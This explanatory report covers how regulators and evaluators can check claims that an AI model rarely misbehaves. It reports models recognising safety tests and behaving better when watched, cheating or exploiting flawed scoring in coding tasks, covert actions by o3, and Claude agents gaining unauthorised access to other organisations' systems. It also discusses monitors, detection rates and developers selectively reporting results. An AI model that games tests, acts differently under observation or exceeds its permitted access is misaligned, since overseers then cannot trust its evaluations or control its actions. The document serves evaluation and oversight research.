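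Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internals can largely separate tests from real use. But in the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested about as often as previous models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Chinese models' recognition of tests had risen from near zero to close to American levels within a few months. The finding came from Neo Research, which tested Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

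### From recognition to behaviour

A model could recognise every test and still behave exactly as it does with users, in which case the original bound on its rate of misbehaviour would still hold. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to alter the model's recognition of tests and see whether it behaves differently.

Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the share of runs with covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning into other runs, the share fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Anthropic suppressed the internal features associated with recognising a test in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and Apollo Research describes the result as some increase in certain forms of misaligned behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research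 group FAR.AI, reports that when Anthropic suppressed features linked to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more and mentioned less often that it was being tested.

A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports doing this in a programming environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line about a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut from 34% to 7%, but cut Fable 5.1's share only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated in almost no runs in most of the other trap environments, but it exploited flawed scoring in an ordinary programming task. Its low rate of cheating may therefore come partly from recognising traps. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

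Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar real tasks. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in real work.

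Other results also suggest that recognition and behaviour are only weakly related. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that the ability to recognise a test and the ability to act on that recognition vary independently. Sonnet 5 recognises tests well, but Anthropic reports only modest effects on its behaviour.

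Developers could do more to report how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found recognition in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, counting only transcripts in which readings of the model's internals linked recognition to a concrete choice. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card gives little or no indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a regulator could not use the 43% figure to correct a failure rate.

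If the roughly fivefold effect in Fable 5.2 also applied to the assistant in the example, 3 million clean tests would support a bound of about one in 200,000. With the larger of the two effects in o3, the bound would be about one in 550,000. But these experiments measured misbehaviour that occurred in 7% to 57% of runs, and nobody knows whether the same ratios hold for failures that occur once in a million conversations. A model could also have learned to misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, in which case the ratio could be far larger.

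Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators who test a model without access to its internals should assume that the model always recognises the test and that this materially affects the results. This is a sensible default when a developer must prove a claim of a very low failure rate, although the evidence does not show that recognition affects every result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that one outside evaluator has already declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

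### Volkswagen's emissions software

Car regulators have faced a similar problem. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting nearly half a million diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test. In that test, a car follows a fixed, published pattern of speeds on rollers in a laboratory. The software recognised the test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. It switched the emission controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

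Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed this. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by 2014, after driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The two Volkswagens emitted between 5 and 35 times the limit, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. The BMW's results made it hard to blame the equipment or the driving conditions.

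The European Union had been developing a road test since 2011, and made it compulsory for new types of car from September 2017. Cars still had to pass the laboratory test. Regulators at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and later reduced this allowance.

The equivalent for an AI model is to test it under the conditions of real use, but this is harder for two reasons. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the detection software on purpose, so investigators could look for it in the code, whereas a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. The cars also exceeded the emissions limit during much of an ordinary journey, so a few hours of driving revealed the problem. An assistant's failures may be too rare for such a short test to reveal.

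### Tests built from real traffic

Williams and colleagues' deployment simulation comes closest to testing a model in real use before release. They take a user's conversation with an older model, remove identifying details, and cut it off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply, and a grader checks it. After release, they run the same grader on real traffic to see how accurately the simulation predicted the model's behaviour.

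GPT-5.2 mistook 5.12% of these simulated conversations for tests, almost the same share as in real traffic. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. If the assistant in the example behaved better whenever it suspected a test, it would do so about equally often in the simulation and in real use. Three million simulated conversations without misbehaviour would then again support a bound close to one in a million, provided the conversations it suspected were equally risky in both.

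The forecasts are useful but rough. For 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error was for using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering may reduce. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption for behaviours whose rates changed substantially, which are the ones a regulator would most want to know about.

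Simulation is harder for agents, because the new model may take actions whose results nobody has recorded. Williams and colleagues had another model invent the results, then showed a third model a real run and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. At first, the third model chose the simulation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services.

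Tests built from old conversations can still contain clues that they are tests. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the final messages in real conversations with text from another model, and differences due to the original model's style remained. These differences may matter less when the old and new models come from the same company. Old conversations also lack the requests people will make only once a new model has new abilities.

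### Inspecting reasoning and internal activity

Reading a model's reasoning takes little effort and can reveal that a particular result is unreliable. If the assistant's reasoning mentions a test in half of the clean conversations, the regulator should not count those as ordinary evidence. But reasoning that never mentions a test is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise one, since models often recognise tests without writing it down. This evidence may become even weaker, because Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at controlling what appears in their written reasoning.

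Suppressing recognition inside the model is a more direct way to test how recognition affects behaviour. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with users. Because they had created the difference themselves, they could check that the method worked. But for small models, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that editing the prompts and adjusting activations together changed behaviour in only about 71% of cases, on 200 prompts that had triggered strong recognition.

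If misbehaviour rises after testers suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, the cause may be damage to the model rather than the loss of recognition. Testers can check this by suppressing unrelated features by the same amount. If misbehaviour does not rise, recognition may be harmless, or the suppression may have missed part of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that recognition may be more prevalent than the company believes.

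*The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that validating a probe, or any other indirect measure of recognition, requires data from real use. A probe that separates known tests from known real conversations may still fail on a new model or a more realistic test. Inspection is therefore most useful for finding reasons to distrust a clean result. Outside evaluators can do it only if the developer gives them access to the model's internals.

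### Comparing tests with real use

The most direct check is to compare the failure rate in tests with the rate in real use, as the researchers in West Virginia did with cars. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to track this gap. The comparison needs the same grader and similar situations, or a difference in what users ask could be mistaken for an effect of the model recognising the test.

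A large gap between the failure rates in tests and in real use would show up quickly. Suppose the assistant passed 3 million tests because it recognised 99% of them, and its real failure rate is one in 10,000. A random sample of 30,000 real conversations would have a 95% chance of containing at least one failure. The developer could collect that sample by first releasing the assistant to a small group of users, with about three failures on average. At full scale, the assistant would fail 10,000 times on the first day. A small release is a fair check only if its users resemble the later ones.

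## Disclosure of test sets and access for evaluators

If a developer publishes its test set, outsiders can judge whether the inputs are realistic, run them again on the same model and dispute the grades. But once an adversarial test set (a collection of inputs written or selected to provoke misbehaviour) is public, the developer can train its next model on it. Training on test data, which researchers call contamination, can also happen by accident, because the text developers collect from the web may include copies of the set. Anyone who wants prohibited help can also use the attacks that succeeded, at least until the developer fixes the flaws.

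Suppose the developer in the running example trains its assistant on a published set of 1,000 harmful requests, and the assistant then refuses all of them. If it still fails on 2% of new requests by the same writers, its perfect score is useless as evidence about requests it has not seen. An evaluator with 1,000 of these new requests would find about 20 failures. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore suggests keeping a test's questions or answers private.

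A random sample of ordinary conversations is less vulnerable to contamination, because the developer can draw a new sample for each version of the model. It also contains few conversations that would help an attacker. But the conversations include users' names, medical questions and work documents, so the developer can't simply publish 3 million of them.

### Disclosure to the public, an auditor or the regulator

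The developer could instead show the test only to an auditor or the regulator. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) propose that national authorities certify or accredit outside evaluators, so that the developer would not decide who is qualified. Anyone who checks the test needs to know, though not always in the same detail, what the inputs were, how the developer drew them, how the grader worked, what the developer excluded and how many times it ran the test.

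| Evidence | Public | Accredited auditor | Regulator alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A random sample, without private details or working attacks | All inputs, in a secure setting | All inputs, or a sample that the regulator chooses |
| How the developer drew them | A full description | The description, the code and the traffic records | The same as the auditor |
| Grader | Its instructions and measured error rates | The grader itself and the examples that people labelled | The same as the auditor |
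| Exclusions | The number and the reasons | Every excluded conversation | Every excluded conversation |
| Runs | The number of runs and the result of each | Complete logs, including abandoned runs | Complete logs, with a legal duty to keep them |

Disclosing test sets only to the regulator carries the least risk of leaks, but then nobody else can notice if the regulator makes a mistake or is too lenient. An auditor may have more technical staff than the regulator and can compare several companies, but may depend on those companies for access or income. Many capable researchers among the public have no such ties, but they would see the least.

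A public sample can still show whether a test consists mostly of ordinary requests. If 1,000 randomly chosen inputs all look ordinary, then by the rule of three, at least 99.7% of the whole test probably does too. But the sample would almost certainly miss a few hidden failures. If the developer recorded three failures as clean among 3 million conversations, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including any of them. An auditor would have to run a trusted grader on the full set to find them.

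These forms of disclosure work best together. The developer can publish the method, the counts and a sample, while giving the auditor everything and sending the auditor's full report to the regulator.

### Leaving out the bad results

A model that fails once in 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of passing a 1,000-conversation test without a failure. If the developer runs five such tests, the chance that at least one shows no failures is 90%. A developer that reports only that test has said nothing false about it, but readers will mistake a result that was likely to occur by chance for evidence that the model fails less often than it does.

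Larger tests have the same weakness. If the assistant's failure rate is exactly one in a million, it has a 5% chance of completing 3 million conversations without a failure. If the developer runs five such tests, the chance of at least one clean result is 23%, and with 14 it is just over half. At the list prices used earlier, each test costs about $144,000, so 14 would cost about $2 million, which a large developer could easily afford. A regulator who saw only the clean test would accept the claim, even though the complete record would contain about 42 failures in 42 million conversations, which does not support it.

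Exclusions can have a similar effect. Suppose three conversations in a test of 3 million fail, and the developer drops all three because the users' requests were ambiguous. The upper bound on the failure rate falls from 2.6 in a million to one in a million. Some exclusions are legitimate, for example when a software crash cuts a conversation short. But the developer should write the rule before the test, and whoever applies it should not know which conversations failed. If ambiguity is a reason to exclude a conversation, the developer has to exclude ambiguous conversations without failures too.

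Developers can bias test results without intending to. After a bad result, engineers look for a bug in the test, fix any they find and run the test again, but they may not look for one after a good result. The regulator can allow such reruns if the developer keeps the earlier results and explains why it thinks they are wrong.

Kaur's review showed that published safety reports rarely give even the exact numbers of failures and tests. Readers are therefore unlikely to notice a missing test run.

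### Sealed test sets

A regulator can prevent contamination by keeping an adversarial test set sealed, meaning that the developer never sees the inputs. This is difficult because if the regulator tests the model through the developer's ordinary service, the developer's computers receive every input, and the set may no longer be secret after a single test.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that the developer wants to keep its model secret and the evaluator wants to keep its test set secret. One solution is to run the model inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents neither side can read. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cautions that such tools probably need to become more efficient before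 evaluators can rely on them for large computations. If the developer trusts the regulator with the model's weights, a simpler solution is for the regulator to run a copy on its own computers. Otherwise, the regulator can use a new test set for each evaluation.

Even a secret test set becomes less reliable with use, because the developer learns something from every result. This effect is small if the regulator reports only whether the model passed. If the developer may submit up to ten versions and stops when one passes, the correction for testing many versions raises the number of conversations each version must complete without a failure from 3 million to 5.3 million. If the regulator also reveals which conversations failed, the developer can train on them, and this calculation is no longer valid. The regulator should therefore set a limit on attempts in advance and replace any input that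 the developer has seen.

The regulator can also replace part of the test set after each round. Suppose it keeps 1,000 old prompts and adds 1,000 new ones of similar difficulty. If the next version fails on ten of the new prompts and none of the old ones, a split that one-sided would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 times. The developer has probably trained on the old prompts or on something very similar.

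Rotating test prompts also eases the conflict between secrecy and openness. Once developers have fixed the flaws that the old prompts exposed, the regulator can publish those prompts so that outsiders can judge whether the test was fair. However, outsiders will only see old tests, and the flaws may remain in models that developers no longer update.

### Publishing a fingerprint before the test

A cryptographic fingerprint lets a tester prove later that it did not change the test after seeing the results. The procedure has four steps:

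1. The tester puts the inputs, the sampling method, the grader's version, the exclusion rule and the pass mark into one file, and adds a long random number.
2. A standard program calculates the file's fingerprint. With the widely used SHA-256 method, this is a string of 64 characters.
3. The tester publishes the fingerprint, with the date, before the test begins.
4. After the test, the tester gives the file to an auditor, who recalculates the fingerprint and compares it with the published one.

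Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and finding another file with the same fingerprint is infeasible. The fingerprint also does not reveal what is in the file. The random number stops someone from guessing the contents of a short file and checking the guess against the fingerprint.

The tester can prove that part of the set is genuine without revealing the rest. It can calculate a fingerprint for each conversation, combine the fingerprints in pairs, and keep combining the results in pairs until only one remains, which it publishes. To prove that a particular conversation was among the 3 million, the tester reveals that conversation and 22 of the other fingerprints. The auditor should choose which conversations to check, and only after the tester has published the final fingerprint.

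The developer can also publish a fingerprint of the assistant's answers before anyone grades them, so that it cannot later replace a bad answer with a good one.

A test set's published fingerprint proves only that the file existed on a certain date and has not changed since. The test set may still be biased, and the developer may have trained the model on it. A dishonest developer could also publish fingerprints for 14 test sets and later reveal only the one that the model passed. A public register can prevent this if every planned test gets a number and the developer must report a result for each. But the developer could run tests privately and register a set only once it knew that the model would pass. To rule that out, an evaluator needs access to the developer's records.

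### How much access an evaluator needs

Governments have begun to agree on how outside evaluators should work, but not yet on how they should test a claim of rare misbehaviour. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Its guide recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring in advance, compare automatic grades with human judgments on a representative sample, and record every change they make while refining a test. The claim in the running example is about how likely a model is to misbehave, but the guide mostly covers tests of what a model can do. It leaves out red teams and "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

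Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, based on what the evaluator can do with the model and how much information the developer provides. They designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. The last column of the table applies them to the methods described in earlier sections.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable | Evidence on misbehaviour it allows |
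|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send inputs and read outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk | Random tests and red-team attacks |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internals, such as token probabilities or activations | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | Elicitation probabilities, and probes for test recognition |
| AL3 | White-box: full access, including further training | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result | Suppression of test recognition, and importance sampling from an unsafe version |

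Evaluators with more access than ordinary users can also learn more from an unsuccessful search. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* recommends giving evaluators a version of the model without safety filters or training to refuse. If they cannot get dangerous help from that version, users of the released product probably can't either. This test works well for dangerous capabilities, because a model cannot provide knowledge it lacks. It is less useful for prohibited help that any capable model could provide, since the unfiltered version would readily give that help and the result would not show whether the safeguards work.

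Evaluators also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week may be enough to run an existing test, but it leaves little time to design a new one, debug it and investigate strange results. The longest category in their taxonomy is more than 20 business days.

Developers have good reasons to limit access. An evaluator who studies the safety filters learns how to get past them, and could leak that knowledge. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. People who evaluate several companies may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and records of which files an evaluator opened. These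 safeguards take staff time, which may be why some developers restrict access more than security requires.

### Evaluators inside the company

The developer's internal records contain most of the missing information about the assistant's test, including how many versions the developer tested, which runs it abandoned and whether test prompts ended up in the training data. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with almost as much access as an employee, could look all this up.

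Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three other reasons why testing only the final version of a model is not enough:

- A model can do serious harm inside the company long before its release.
- Many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every use.
- A model may recognise that it is in a test.

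Apollo Research argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

By the end of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had given evaluators access. Anthropic showed METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed both Anthropic's argument and the passages that the company had removed from the public version. The review let outsiders know whether the redactions were reasonable, but Anthropic had put together the case that METR reviewed.

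In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, and that they should not own shares in the company. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication.

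In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The assessment was not about misbehaviour, but it is a good test of the publication rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

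METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. METR could freely share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

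That may be a sound reason, but it leaves readers relying on METR's judgment. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it. Redaction is most harmful in such cases, because other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently. A count of failures would be easier to publish. If METR had been checking the claim in the running example, it could have reported two failures in 6.3 million conversations without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

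### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI described what it wanted from outside assessors. It defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that can be tested with evidence and that includes the conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A safety case combines such claims into a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants assessors to check whether its staff followed the conditions in a safety case.

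Under these principles, developers get time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. The delay is sensible for a working attack, which would otherwise reach criminals before the fix. But if the developer fixes the problem first, the assessor's finding describes an old version, and the new one needs its own test. A report should therefore give results for both versions.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors, each with a separate task.

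In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research explains that it is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert human control. One of the four claims it will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This resembles a claim that misbehaviour is rare. If the logs showed no attempts, the strength of that evidence would likewise depend on how many tasks the logs cover and what share of attempts the monitoring would catch.

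METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can choose its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes this but thinks it looks much like contract work.

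Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms for a planned six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' unedited reasoning and many transcripts from earlier runs. OpenAI must approve the staff and will decide on any requests for more access. Transluce will take no payment, and it will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

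All this gives the assessors much more information than a black-box test would. They cannot publish all of it:

- OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo Research cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo Research can say so.
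- OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can disclose whether this meaningfully affected its conclusions.
- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A regulator could ask for them too. A finding can reasonably be kept from the public because it would help a competitor, but that is seldom a reason to withhold it from an authority that must protect trade secrets.

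### Doubts about independence

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who points out that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

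The restriction on conversations matters for a claim of rare misbehaviour because employees know things that aren't in the records. An engineer might mention a test that the company abandoned, or a kind of conversation that its sampling program always skips. If the company has to take part in the discussion, the engineer may stay silent.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with an unqualified no. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also considers METR too small, and objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place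 in banks, but those supervisors do not need the bank's permission.

The objection about revocable authority is the most serious because it applies to any evaluator, however honest. An evaluator who expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften it. METR's disclosure about the redactions was awkward for Anthropic, which counts against METR being merely a friendly reviewer. But the disclosure doesn't show what METR would do if Anthropic threatened to end the arrangement. A law guaranteeing access or a public fund to pay evaluators would remove much of this pressure, although neither would address friendships between evaluators and company staff.

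Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Until they do, she says, the wider research community needs to see and debate the evidence, and an insider's private verdict is a poor substitute. This is persuasive for loss of control but applies less to the running example, where the sampling methods are well established and the disputes are mostly about whether the developer followed them. An embedded evaluator is well placed to settle those disputes.

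### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods, carry out and document adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. By default, this category includes models trained with more than 10^25 calculations.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, including test results. If the documents are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For that evaluation, it can request access to the model through a programming interface or to the source code. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever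 is higher. The Commission could ask the developer in the example for all 14 test results.

Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Code requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, which means that a test must be sound in itself, its results must hold outside the test, and it must give the same results when repeated. Signatories must also give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues criticise the Code for not specifying what "appropriate" means in practice. In their reading, their three levels correspond to the Code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes.

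California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to use outside evaluators. They must report critical safety incidents to the state. They may redact trade secrets and security information from published documents, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as possible and keep the full text for five years.

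In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) describe this approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while letting public bodies check their claims. They report that the approach has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and argue that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A false claim about how often the assistant helps with everyday fraud would mostly fall outside that rule, so the state would have to rely on general consumer law.

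The AI Act, the Code of Practice and SB 53 set no maximum rate of misbehaviour for general-purpose models. Under the Code, developers define and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, mention "probabilistic thresholds" for testing but give no figures and leave the provider to choose thresholds that suit the system's purpose. A regulator could use the Act to check whether the assistant really fails less than once in a million conversations, but not to decide whether 100 failures a day is acceptable.

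## Records from models in use

The assistant in the running example holds 100 million conversations a day, so it reaches 3 million, the size of a clean pre-release test, every 43 minutes. These conversations come from real users, and the model is unlikely to misclassify them as a test. However, the evidence arrives too late to prevent the first failures, and the logs may contain failures that nobody has noticed.

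### From logs to an upper bound

To turn logs into evidence, a regulator needs to know the number of conversations *N*, the share *s* that the developer monitors, and the detection rate *d*, which is the chance that the monitor catches a failure in a conversation it checks. If the monitor catches no failures, the rule of three gives

upper bound = 3/(*N* × *s* × *d*)

If the developer monitors all 100 million conversations from one day with a monitor that catches half of all failures, and it finds none, the log provides as much evidence as 50 million perfectly graded conversations with no failures. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then about one in 17 million.

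With this much exposure, the records can support the developer's claim even if they include some failures. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, the monitor would catch an average of 50 failures a day. By the Clopper-Pearson method, 38 or fewer failures in a day would support the claim.

How the developer chooses which conversations to monitor matters more than how many it monitors. A random tenth of the traffic would give a bound of one in 1.7 million, which is enough. If the developer monitors 90% but leaves out everyone who has opted out of data collection, the remaining 10% could contain any number of failures, and people who want help with a crime have a good reason to opt out.

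Monitoring a random tenth of conversations also costs much less. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, monitoring every conversation produces 100,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 1,000 full-time reviewers, compared with about 100 for a random tenth.

To measure the detection rate, the developer needs failures that someone found without the monitor. Suppose users reported 40 failures of an earlier version, and the monitor had caught 20 of them. The true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 34%, which would weaken the bound from one in 17 million to about one in 11 million. Even this weaker bound may be too optimistic, because people who wanted prohibited help and got it will not report it. The detection rate is also an average across types of failure. If a monitor catches every failure involving weapons and none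 involving fraud, its detection rate may be 50%, but a log with no flagged failures is no evidence that the model doesn't assist with fraud.

The formula also assumes that conversations are independent and that use does not change. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during the life of one OpenAI model than between that model and the next. Part of the variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions. Whatever the cause, a day without observed misbehaviour is weak evidence about the following month.

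### What developers have found in their logs

OpenAI has published failure rates from real ChatGPT traffic. The table gives some of them, in failures per 100,000 replies. Another OpenAI model judged which replies were failures.

| Prohibited content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
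| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

The limit in the running example is 0.1 failures per 100,000 conversations. Only GPT-5's rate for extremism is that low. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations across all four models, so that rate is probably based on a single failure.

These rates cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. Williams and colleagues used conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, API traffic, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. A regulator would need further evidence to apply the rates to those uses.

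Williams and colleagues also searched about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance, and found none. They assumed that their audit would detect any new kind that occurred at least ten times in the sample. A kind with a true rate of 29 in a million would occur about 20 times on average, and almost certainly at least ten times. The search could therefore rule out new kinds above that rate, but not ones near one in a million. The assumption about the audit is largely untested. The main evidence for it is that the same method would have found one earlier problem, which was fairly common.

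Outside researchers usually cannot see such logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested public conversations as a substitute. They had newer OpenAI models write the last reply in about 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection, then compared the failure rates with those in real traffic. In 95% of cases, the estimate was within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely related to work by agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. Public conversations can therefore show roughly which ordinary failures are common, but they are a poor substitute for records of agents at work.

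A developer can also overlook part of its own logs. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which the model had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Anthropic discovered the set only while assembling transcripts for METR.

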